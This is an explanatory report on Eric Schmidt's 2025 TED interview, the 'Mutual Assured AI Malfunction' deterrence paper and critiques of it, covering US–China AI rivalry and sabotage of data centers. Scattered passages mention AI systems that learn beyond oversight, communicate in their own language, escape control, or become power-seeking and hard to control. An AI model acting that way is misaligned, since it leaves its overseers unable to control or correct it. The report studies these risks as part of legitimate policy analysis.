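# Eric Schmidt's TED 2025 interview on self-improving AI and deterrence between the US and China

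## The interview, the speakers and the ideas it assumes

On 11 April 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave an interview about artificial intelligence (AI) at the TED conference in Vancouver. He told the technologist Bilawal Sidhu that the public underrates AI and that a shortage of electricity limits its growth. He also warned that a state about to lose a race to superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could bomb its rival's data centers. TED released the recording on 15 May under the title *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped* (2025). TED's *Artificial intelligence* playlist lists its length as 25 minutes and 37 seconds.

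The interview took place on the last day of a five-day conference with the theme "Humanity Reimagined". Corporate Event News reported in *Humanity Reimagined* (2025) that AI was a leading topic in the program of 88 talks. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a TED interview the same day, according to TEDxTallinn's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman talks ChatGPT, AI agents and superintelligence*.

### The two speakers

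Sidhu curates technology for TED and scouts for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to AWE's *Bilawal Sidhu*. He also hosts The TED AI Show and spent six years at Google as a senior product manager, according to fxguide's *fxpodcast #371*. He and Schmidt knew each other from Google, and the tone on stage was friendly. Sidhu raised objections about open models and surveillance, but he took up the bombing scenario with the words "if this is true" and never asked how likely it was.

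Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and afterwards its executive chairman and technical adviser. He also led the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, from 2016 to 2020. From 2018 to 2021 he led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary federal body that Congress directed to recommend how the country should use AI for its defense. His witness biography for a House hearing the week of the TED interview, *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, lists both posts. In October 2021, the month the commission dissolved, he launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that recommends ways to strengthen American competitiveness in AI and other technologies. Its board included the commission's co-chair, Robert Work, according to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021).

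He also has business interests in the subject. In March 2025 he bought control of the rocket maker Relativity Space and became its chief executive. Months later he co-founded Bolt Data & Energy to build power plants and data centers in West Texas, according to Blum (2026) in *How former Google CEO Eric Schmidt is motivated by Henry Kissinger*. Bolt stands to profit if what he told the TED audience about electricity proves right.

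The nuclear comparisons in the interview owe much to Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who died in 2023. According to Blum, the two met when Schmidt invited Kissinger to Google's headquarters, where Kissinger told employees that their company threatened civilization. They became close friends and wrote two books on AI: *The Age of AI* (2021), with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, and *Genesis* (2024), with the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie. At a Harvard event described in The Conf's *Kissinger and the Future of AI*, the political scientist Graham Allison recalled that Kissinger regarded AI as a problem somewhat like nuclear weapons. At 100, Kissinger was still trying to start talks between the United States and China on limiting AI arms, according to the Nixon Foundation (2025).

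Schmidt said on stage that Kissinger had also asked him and Mundie to hold Track II dialogues with the Chinese, according to Coconote's transcript, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*. These are talks between people outside government, such as scholars, executives and retired officials. One such series held its third meeting by video on 28 February 2025, six weeks before the interview. *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2025), a notice from the Chinese host, CPIFA, lists Mundie and the former treasury secretary Larry Summers as the American co-chairs. CPIFA described the rest of the American group only as a rotating set of leaders, so it is unclear whether Schmidt took part.

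### Superintelligence, self-improvement and deterrence

The definition of superintelligence above comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a policy paper published a month before the interview. Superintelligence is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that is about as capable as people in all areas. Schmidt told the TED audience that the arrival of both would be the most important event in human society in 500 or perhaps 1,000 years.

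AI might reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work that makes AI better and each gain speeds up the next. Hendrycks and colleagues use the narrower term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous research by a large population of AIs, which excludes AI that assists human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

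On stage, Schmidt defined recursive self-improvement differently, as the point where "the computer is off learning, and you don't know what it's learning". This definition describes a loss of oversight. A system could meet it without improving any faster than before, but Schmidt's account of the race between rivals depends on how fast systems improve.

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then run or modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Schmidt mostly said "open source", a term that strictly covers more than the weights.

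Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect a response whose harm would outweigh the action's benefits. The standard example is mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough weapons to destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so whichever attacked first would also have been destroyed. Deterrence succeeds when nobody has to carry out the threat, whereas preemption, a word Schmidt used on stage, means actually attacking a rival before it gains a decisive advantage.

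*Superintelligence Strategy* applies this Cold War thinking to AI. Schmidt wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The three argue that the great powers are already in a standoff resembling MAD, in which a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their strategy also includes measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen states' own economies and armed forces.

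### Tariffs, chips and DeepSeek

The United States and China were in a tariff fight the week of the interview. On Thursday 10 April the White House clarified that its rate on Chinese imports was 145 percent, and on Friday, the day Schmidt spoke, China announced a rate of 125 percent on American goods, DW (2025) reported. Schmidt's phrase on stage, "reciprocating 145-percent tariffs", overstated the Chinese rate. He worried that China could withhold the packaging, glue and small components that American computer makers depend on, which he called boring but incredibly important. Beijing had just tightened its export controls on rare earth minerals, which many technologies need, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

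The United States was trying to keep the most advanced AI chips out of Chinese hands. Schmidt said that the Chinese participants in his Track II talks raised this more than any other issue. When the two governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side also rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure", as Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who joined Kissinger and Schmidt for a discussion of AI in Beijing in 2019, writes in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* that the American restrictions are meant to hold back China's technological development.

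The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights in January 2025. According to Schmidt, DeepSeek's engineers got around the shortage of chips by finding more efficient algorithms. Because they published the results, American developers could adopt the same methods immediately.

Earlier that week, on 9 April, Schmidt had testified in Washington on AI and energy before a House committee. In *Opening Statement*, the committee's chairman, Guthrie (2025), traced the hearing to a presentation that Schmidt had given on *Genesis*. Iyer (2025), in *Transcript*, lists Wang as another witness. Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025) quotes Schmidt telling the lawmakers "We need to get there first" about AI more intelligent than humans. Two days later, in Vancouver, he described what a rival might do to a country about to build such AI first.

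### The conversation

Sidhu began with a photograph from 2016, the year AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Schmidt recalled that in roughly the second game, AlphaGo played a move no one had seen in the game's 2,500-year history. He explained that the program always tried to keep its chance of winning above 50 percent, and that this calculation produced the move. He, Kissinger and Mundie began discussing how a computer could come up with something people had never thought of. Schmidt dates the AI revolution from that point.

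Schmidt argued that AI is underhyped because systems can now plan, while most people, he said, still judge AI by ChatGPT, which struck them as wonderfully fluent but prone to mistakes. Since then, developers had built the planning systems using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. He pointed to OpenAI's o3 and to DeepSeek R1, which work on a problem by going "forward and back", trying a step and revising it. He had also bought a rocket company without knowing the field, and was studying it with "deep research" systems that compute for 15 minutes to write a single paper. He expects that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) will eventually run all business processes and pass work to one another in ordinary English. He cited no test results for any of this. He was extrapolating from about two years of progress and his own experience as a user,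 which is a reasonable basis for saying that ChatGPT is an outdated standard for judging AI, but a weaker basis for a forecast about every business process.

When Sidhu asked what could slow AI down, Schmidt named electricity first and cited an estimate that the United States needs another 90 gigawatts. He did not expect better algorithms to remove the problem, because planning takes at least 100 times more computation, perhaps 1,000 times. Data troubled him less because, although developers had run out of it, AI can generate more. He also named a limit of knowledge, which he said he did not understand. In his account, scientific discoveries typically happen when a brilliant person recognizes a pattern from one field in an unrelated one and applies the first field's tools there. He said that the AI systems of April 2025 could not do this and that he was working on the problem.

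Sidhu then raised the proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, that laboratories should stop developing autonomous agents. Schmidt answered that stopping does not work in a globally competitive market and that the industry needs guardrails. He said people must be able to observe what agents are doing and should unplug them if they start to communicate in their own language. He also endorsed a similar limit on weapons, a Pentagon rule that he described as requiring "meaningful human control".

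Schmidt then turned from weapons to China. He said that American companies were keeping most of their leading models closed, that China was likely to lead in open source, and that open models spread around the world very quickly. He thought this was dangerous because of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and more so "in a nuclear-threat way". To explain the nuclear threat, he described a scenario in which Sidhu was "the good guy", six months ahead on the path to superintelligence, and Schmidt was the rival who ran out of other options and bombed Sidhu's data center.

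Schmidt never mentions MAIM or *Superintelligence Strategy* in the Coconote transcript. A month after publishing a paper on the subject, he even said that "the foreign policy people have not thought about this". Readers could learn of the connection the next day from BNN Bloomberg's *Canada has answer to energy needs in AI race, ex-Google CEO says* (2025).

He also never said outright that the lagging rival, whom he called "Mr. Evil" in contrast to "Mr. Good", is China. That is still a natural inference, because he placed Sidhu's side at Google, told the story straight after comparing American and Chinese models, and said soon afterwards that only the US and China would spend the billions that superintelligence requires.

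Sidhu's main challenge was to ask whether open-source AI, which Schmidt had urged the United States to embrace, would hand capabilities to adversaries and speed up their work. Schmidt called this one of the hardest problems and did not offer an answer. He said that science and much of Google's technology were built on shared code, and that the industry's consensus was that open models did not yet pose a national or global danger, but he could see how they might. He added that Kissinger had thought war with China would most likely start by accident, and had in mind the summer of 1914, when a small event escalated into the First World War.

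Sidhu then turned to surveillance, observing that measures against the misuse of AI can themselves resemble Orwell's *1984*. Schmidt replied that misinformation has made some proof of identity necessary, but that it need not reveal who a person is. He and Sidhu agreed on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement (here, "I am a human being") without disclosing anything else. Schmidt considered it largely a business decision whether companies build systems that protect freedom or restrict it.

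Schmidt hoped to see AI eradicate diseases. He mentioned a nonprofit that aims to identify every human drug target within two years and a startup that has "allegedly" found a way to cut the cost of late-stage clinical trials by a factor of ten. He also wanted a personal tutor for everyone, in their own language, and an assistant for the overworked nurses and village doctors who provide much of the world's health care. He believed the technology for tutoring already worked, so he concluded that the obstacle to it must be economic.

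Schmidt thought people would still have work. He joked that lawyers would conduct more sophisticated lawsuits and politicians would have more platforms from which to mislead. He foresaw a shortage of people, saying that with birth rates in Asia at about one child per couple, a shrinking number of workers will have to support the old. In making this point, he cited a study, without naming it, that projects productivity growth of around 30 percent a year. At that rate, output per worker would double in less than three years and grow almost fourteenfold in ten. Schmidt acknowledged that the figure rests on "a lot of assumptions" about agents, discovery and scale, and said that the economists he had consulted had no models for growth of this kind. Listeners could not check those assumptions without the study's name, so the figure is best taken as an indication of how large a change he expects.

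Schmidt closed by comparing the AI transition to a marathon and telling the audience to "ride the wave, but ride it every day". He warned that artists, teachers, physicians and business people who do not use AI will lose their relevance compared with colleagues who do. His last example came from enterprise software, his own background. A protocol from the AI company Anthropic lets a model connect directly to a company's databases, and Schmidt expected it to eliminate the industry that sells the connectors.

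## Schmidt's scenario of a rival six months behind

Schmidt cast himself as the one six months behind, and thought this position would be hopeless in AI because "it is the slope of your improvement that determines everything", according to Coconote. He granted that it sounds "pretty good", and in most industries a company can do well while six months behind its rival.

The slope is the rate at which a side's AI improves. Schmidt's example was a developer such as OpenAI that has 1,000 programmers and is creating a million AI programmers, which need only electricity and never quit. He described the mechanism more fully a year later, in The Singju Post's *Moonshots 241 w/ Eric Schmidt* (2026). A company with 1,000 researchers switches on an AI research agent and runs as many copies as its electricity supply allows, perhaps a million. The company tests whether each new system beats the last and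 keeps the changes that work. The improved systems then do the next round of research, and the slope steepens. Schmidt said that everyone he knows in San Francisco believes this, but that it had not happened yet.

Schmidt called AI a "network-effect" business. The term usually describes a product that becomes more useful as more people join it, such as a telephone network. A million AI programmers would give a different advantage, because the AI would be working to improve itself. A secret government laboratory with no customers could also have that advantage.

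### What a six-month head start is worth

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a tenfold speed-up, which gives a figure for the slope. The arithmetic below is an illustration based on that figure alone, and appears in neither the paper nor the interview. It measures progress in old-pace years, where one old-pace year is the progress human researchers make in a year without a recursion.

Suppose the leader starts a recursion today and the rival reaches the same starting point in six months. At ten times the old pace, the leader makes five years' worth of progress in those six months. Its lead therefore grows from half a year to five years before the rival's recursion begins. The table shows how that lead, measured in years of progress at the old pace, might develop.

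| Assumption | 6 months after the leader starts | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep a tenfold speed-up | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Each side's speed-up doubles every six months | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| The speed-up ends after ten old-pace years of progress | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| The rival copies the leader's system at 12 months | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If the speed-up stays at tenfold, both sides make five years of progress at the old pace every six months, and the lead stays the same. If the speed-up keeps growing, the leader reaches a twentyfold speed-up when the rival reaches tenfold, so the lead widens. If the gains run out, the leader drops back to the old pace while the rival is still moving ten times as fast, and the lead shrinks back to half a year. If the rival copies the leader's work and has the hardware to run it, the lead closes at once.

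The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the claim that the laggard can never catch up. Unless it copies the leader, the rival reaches every level exactly six months later, even if the lead, measured in years of progress at the old pace, keeps doubling. A state could trail by six months forever without falling under anyone's control. To dominate its rival, the leader would have to use its six-month lead to stop the rival from following, or run so much more hardware that it moves through every level faster than the rival does.

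Schmidt assumed that the leader could do this, since it would have the tools "to reinvent the world and in particular, destroy me". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) makes the same assumption more explicit. It argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop "superweapons" and even undermine nuclear deterrence.

The nuclear precedent is less dramatic than Schmidt's scenario. America's monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted roughly four years before the Soviet Union caught up, as Hendrycks and Schmidt recall in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. Unlike self-improving AI, however, an atomic bomb does not help design its successor. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Hendrycks (2025) concedes that complete power over the world would probably require getting around mutual assured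 destruction, which he calls "a high bar".

Much also depends on how long a recursion would take. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections put superintelligence months to years after a recursion starts. If six months were enough, the leader would finish before the rival had begun. If it took two years, the rival would have eighteen months to run its own recursion or interfere with the leader's.

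### From theft to bombing

Playing the rival who is behind, Schmidt first tries to steal the leader's code, but the leader's security is too good. He sends in human agents and fails again. He then tries to alter the leader's model, hoping to do enough damage to end up "one day ahead". When that fails, he says his next choice is to bomb the data center, which would hold the leader back but, unlike stolen code, would not help him catch up.

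Schmidt called this character Mr. Evil, but a state need not be evil to reason this way. In an earlier TIME article, he and Hendrycks reversed the roles, writing that the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers if Beijing came close to a superintelligence that could improve itself.

Even if the trailing country isn't certain that it will lose, it may fear waiting more than war if it sees a serious chance of permanent subjection. It cannot rely on promises of restraint, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia. The faster AI improves, the less time the trailing country has to find out whether its fears are justified.

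Schmidt did not say how the leader would respond to a bombing. If the two sides are the United States and China, bombing a data center means attacking the territory of a nuclear power. The laggard would have to believe that losing the race is worse than the consequences of attacking, and the slope argument alone does not show that it would be.

Schmidt anticipated disbelief, asking "do you think I'm insane?" He said that such conversations "are occurring around nuclear opponents today" and that "legitimate people" consider preemption the only solution. He did not name these people, and it is unclear from his wording whether they were discussing AI or older nuclear disputes, so the remark is weak evidence that any government is considering strikes on data centers.

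Schmidt also complained that society has no language for the problem. He expected the problem to arrive in "probably five years", or around 2030, which he thought left time to talk. He gave no reason for this date. Three months later, on the podcast Moonshots (2025), he said he expected superintelligence itself "within 10 years".

Mr. Evil bombs the data center after working through his options, but Schmidt's comparison with 1914 concerns Kissinger's fear of a war that starts by accident. The two dangers could combine if a state misread its rival. A laggard might overestimate the leader's progress and strike needlessly, or a leader might mistake attempted theft for the start of a larger attack. Schmidt said that one could imagine "a series of steps" of this kind leading to a global catastrophe.

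### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the same fear of falling behind and adds a fear of accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's project threatens a state's survival whether it succeeds or fails. A rival that controls a superintelligence can dominate everyone else, while an AI that escapes control endangers all states, including the one that built it. A state could therefore want to stop the project even if it trusted the other government's intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even allies would be gravely concerned.

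*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible responses on an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage and overt cyberattacks to kinetic attacks on data centers, and then to wider hostilities. In its account, states are likely to threaten or use the lower rungs long before a war. A state that can foresee this has little reason to begin a bid for dominance, because its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded.

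The threat works only if data centers are hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues write that no state can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could attack before it was finished. Even after it was finished, they could recruit its employees. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI laboratories is "remarkably lax" and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. In their view, a state could fix these weaknesses only slowly and at great expense, and would lose ground in the race while it did so.

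Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state acts before it is attacked, once it sees a rival's project as an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the word "preemption" for this and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. In their view, MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify, and need not bring permanent peace.

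The authors do not expect this standoff to remain stable without help, and they propose several measures:

- States should make the thresholds and the ladder clear in advance, so that a rival knows what would provoke sabotage and does not mistake a limited act for the start of a war. The main threshold is an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja consider "AGI" too vague to serve as one, although they think some deliberate ambiguity can help.
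- States should build data centers far from cities. A physical strike would then kill fewer people and be less likely to set off a wider war.
- Rivals should be able to inspect each other's data centers. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks suggests that AI inspectors could examine a project's code and report only whether it complies, which would protect its other secrets.
- States should avoid hardening their projects against sabotage, since a rival could see this as preparation for a bid for dominance.

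On Moonshots, Schmidt added that governments should know where all the advanced chips are, and said that the chips themselves could report their location.

These measures keep each side's projects visible and vulnerable to the other. Governments do not normally want this for their most valuable technology, and whether they would accept it is one of the main disputes about MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* also leaves room for a recursion in the long run, if it is slow and closely supervised by humans.

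### The case against a Manhattan Project

The theory has a direct consequence for American policy because a congressional commission had proposed in 2024 that the country develop AI with superhuman intelligence through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright said, around the time the paper appeared, that the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project".

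Hendrycks and colleagues object that such a plan assumes rivals will let it succeed, when rivals would more likely treat an open American bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival and sabotage it. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* also lists practical difficulties. Rivals could easily detect and target the data centers. Many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. Protecting the project's secrets from a superpower would take so much time and money that American AI would become less competitive.

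Hendrycks and Schmidt still want the United States to compete, and in TIME they call for more domestic chip manufacturing, better surveillance of rival AI programs and stronger cyberattack capabilities. Schmidt's testimony to Congress two days before the interview, that the country needed to "get there first", is harder to reconcile with the paper. The two positions are compatible only if rivals can tell an ordinary lead from a bid for monopoly, and in Schmidt's TED scenario Mr. Evil does not distinguish between them.

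### How the stage version differs from the paper

Both versions include nearly the same steps of escalation but differ on which ones work. In the paper, sabotage is relatively easy, so a worried state can stop a rival's project without bombing it. Hendrycks and colleagues call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary" and consider the standoff potentially stable. On stage, every softer step fails because Sidhu's side, which is ahead, has good security, as a responsible developer normally would. That leaves Schmidt's side with no alternative to bombing.

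The stage version is also one-sided, since Sidhu's side never threatens anything in return and nothing deters Schmidt. Schmidt mentioned Kissinger's role in designing nuclear deterrence just before telling the story, but the story is about deterrence failing.

Schmidt gave a third version on Moonshots, this time naming the United States as the country ahead and China as the one behind. He left out the bombing and made the threat mutual. When the American project crosses a line that threatens China's sovereignty, China is "highly tempted" to launch a cyberattack to slow it down. Schmidt said that "we have to engineer it" so that the United States could do the same to China, which would make both sides careful.

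This account is closer to the paper, but not identical. The paper presents MAIM as a situation that already exists, while Schmidt described something people still have to build. He also relied on retaliation, which Hendrycks and Khoja regard as unnecessary. He assumed that everyone reaches superintelligence at roughly the same time, whereas the TED scenario is frightening because one side gets there first.

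Schmidt repeated the TED version of the scenario in a June 2025 keynote at an AI exhibition in Washington, according to Goldman (2025) in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*. Goldman links the scenario to the doctrine of mutual malfunction and traces that doctrine to Schmidt's 2021 book with Kissinger and Huttenlocher, although the 2025 paper presents the concept as new.

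Together, the versions imply that better security can make a physical strike more tempting. A worried laggard would presumably choose the least dangerous option that works, such as stealing the leader's model to close the gap or sabotaging the project to buy time. If security blocks both, the laggard is just as afraid but can only negotiate, accept defeat or attack. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

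This is why the paper does not recommend the strongest possible security. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that a company could keep out a determined superpower, and warn that trying would "heighten MAIM escalation risks". In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks advises developers to concentrate on defending against terrorists and disloyal insiders. But a superpower that can steal a model can also copy and use it, so the leader in Schmidt's scenario would give up some of its advantage in order to leave its rival an alternative to war.

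Bombing a data center would destroy the machines but not copies of the model stored elsewhere, which limits the temptation to strike. One of the hosts of Moonshots pointed out that training a superintelligent model might take a huge data center, but the finished model could run on four to eight chips. Schmidt agreed that such models might not stay in a few guarded places. Bombing could still slow recursive self-improvement, since running a million AI researchers would take far more computing power than that. A strike would be most effective before the leader had finished training the model and distributed copies. A rival that could no longer steal or sabotage would therefore have a reason to strike early, when it would know least about how close the leader was.

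## How the scenario was received and what its critics say

By June 2025, Goldman was calling the interview "highly-publicized" in Fortune. When Schmidt repeated the scenario in a keynote at SCSP's AI+ Expo, protesters outside chanted "No tech for genocide". The dissent Goldman reported there was about AI in warfare generally. The Red Cross, for example, had a booth where it asked visitors whether AI makes wars better or worse.

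Goldman appears to have mistakenly attributed the doctrine to the 2021 book, which Kissinger co-wrote. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* credits the doctrine to the 2025 paper, as does the paper itself, which appeared more than a year after Kissinger's death.

The idea of bombing a data center is older than the paper. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He proposed airstrikes to enforce an agreement, whereas Schmidt's Mr. Evil considers bombing to avoid losing a race. David Abecassis mentions Yudkowsky's proposal in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published on the day Schmidt spoke in Vancouver.

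The press had covered the paper before the interview. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, led with the prospect of foreign nations blowing up data centers, but also quoted the paper's statement that such attacks were unlikely to be needed. Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Suggests Countries Could Engage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)* was more hostile. It pointed out that Schmidt's company White Stork was building autonomous drones and that Wang's Scale AI had signed a Pentagon contract that week. It accused both men of "selling a vision of the world and their solutions", but conceded that sabotaging dangerous AI projects might be a good thing. Schmidt's and Wang's business interests are a reason to check the paper's argument closely, but Gizmodo did not find a flaw in the deterrence logic. Specialists have proposed several flaws, and their critiques address the paper, which gives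 the reasoning that Schmidt left out on stage.

### Whether a rival can tell when to act

A state that plans to disable a rival's AI project has to know when the project becomes dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it can, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He reads the deterrence paper as relying mainly on watching computing power, chips and data centers, but a breakthrough could equally come from a new algorithm, a new architecture or a way to learn from less data. He cites DeepSeek's R1, which surprised both developers and senior American policymakers.

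A state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that China was pulling ahead, and sabotage what was really a national cloud-computing service. Or it might miss a new architecture until China already had superintelligence. Arnold adds that a state could spread false information to appear less advanced than it is. Spies who can measure a project's progress may also be able to steal from it, so the project's owner has little reason to tolerate them.

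The paper's answer is that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state needs the inspections to tell whether its rival has crossed a threshold, and until it can tell, it cannot credibly threaten to act at that threshold. The state could instead threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI, but Abecassis expects states to resist such blackmail.

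Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would make states fear and misjudge each other with or without MAIM. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. For example, American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be.

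This answers half of the objection. A vague threshold can make the leading country cautious because it does not know how far it can go, but it does not help the country that is behind decide whether the data center it is watching is the one to attack.

### Whether sabotage achieves enough

Developers monitor training closely, so Abecassis expects them to notice most interference and restart from an earlier version of the model. Attacks on the hardware might not be much more effective. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never halted them. He calls this a limited sample, and the results of such games also depend on their designers' assumptions.

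Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND doubts that missiles would achieve more. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A developer could also rebuild, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

RAND's first response to the paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), appeared eight days later. It questions why the threat of sabotage would persuade a state to give up its project, since the state loses the project whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals destroy it.

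A simple calculation, which does not come from RAND, illustrates the problem. Suppose a project is worth V to a state, rivals would wreck it with probability p, and a wrecked project would leave the state worse off by C than if it had given up, through wasted money, damage or escalation. Giving up is worth zero, and continuing has an expected value of (1 − p)V − pC. Giving up is therefore better only if C is greater than V(1 − p)/p.

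- If C is zero, the state should continue unless sabotage is certain to succeed.
- If sabotage works half the time, C has to exceed the full value of the project.
- If sabotage works nine times in ten, C has to exceed only a ninth of that value.

When the prize is world dominance, its value (V) is enormous. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably have to include threats of punishment beyond the project itself, such as attacks on other assets, which would carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

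In effect, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that C is large. A state that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its rivals would respond with increasingly severe measures. Even if it kept going, a threat aimed specifically at an intelligence recursion could push it toward safer methods. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy adds another disadvantage in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, his December 2025 review of the debate. He writes that China could plant malicious code in American models, or just claim to have done so, and the United States might then hesitate to use them for military purposes.

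The delay needed depends on what the saboteur wants. Mr. Evil is six months behind, so delaying his rival by slightly more than six months would put him ahead, provided nobody did the same to him. A state that wants nobody to build superintelligence would only gain time from the same attack. The objection that sabotage only causes delay is therefore weaker against Schmidt's scenario than against the paper, whose strategy is meant to prevent a bid for dominance altogether.

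### Whether the saboteur can itself be deterred

Nuclear deterrence works because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, its source is clear and the victim can still strike back. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven such conditions and judge that MAIM fails four and may fail the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the nuclear comparison unhelpful because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. It also does not require anyone to identify the attacker, since a developer may fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

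That reply addresses attribution but not the more serious objection that the victim of sabotage may retaliate, so a threat to sabotage can itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat as evidence that vague thresholds deter. If they are right, that threat should also deter China from any cyberattack on American data centers severe enough to matter.

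Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the scenario closest to Schmidt's in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They expect security at frontier projects to improve, partly because AI will help find and fix weaknesses. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, MAIM would depend on missiles alone, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation". A state might then fire on a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training its most advanced system there. In Schmidt's TED scenario, good security also leaves bombing as the last option, but the attacker knows which data center to hit.

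Fear of being attacked could also make each side strike sooner. Arnold describes a spiral in which a state attacks first because it expects its rival to attack as soon as superintelligence seems close. The RAND researchers warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in an earlier commentary that Mazarr quotes. They had also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression" and that the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance.

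Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence outright, because an unrestrained race would also increase the danger of nuclear escalation, and they cannot say which danger is greater. They add that systems a state builds to prevail over a powerful rival may be more inclined to seek power, which would make them harder for people to control. A slower race would leave more time to work on that problem.

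### What if progress is gradual?

The remaining objection is that a country could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none of them seems to justify an attack, which Wildeford and Delaney call the "salami slicing problem." Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that attacks also would not stop progress in algorithms and chips, which does not depend on huge data centers in known locations. They expect those improvements to eventually make today's concentrations of hardware unnecessary, so deterrence could slow AI down but not halt it permanently.

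Mazarr goes further and doubts that the emergency that MAIM assumes will arise. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields. Many of its benefits would take years to show because people would still have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. In that case, no single advance would let one country dominate, and a trailing country would have no good reason to risk a war.

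Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that states cannot base their security on the hope that those companies are wrong. This is a good reason to prepare for a sudden change, but a weaker reason to threaten attacks, because the threats would do harm even if the change never came.

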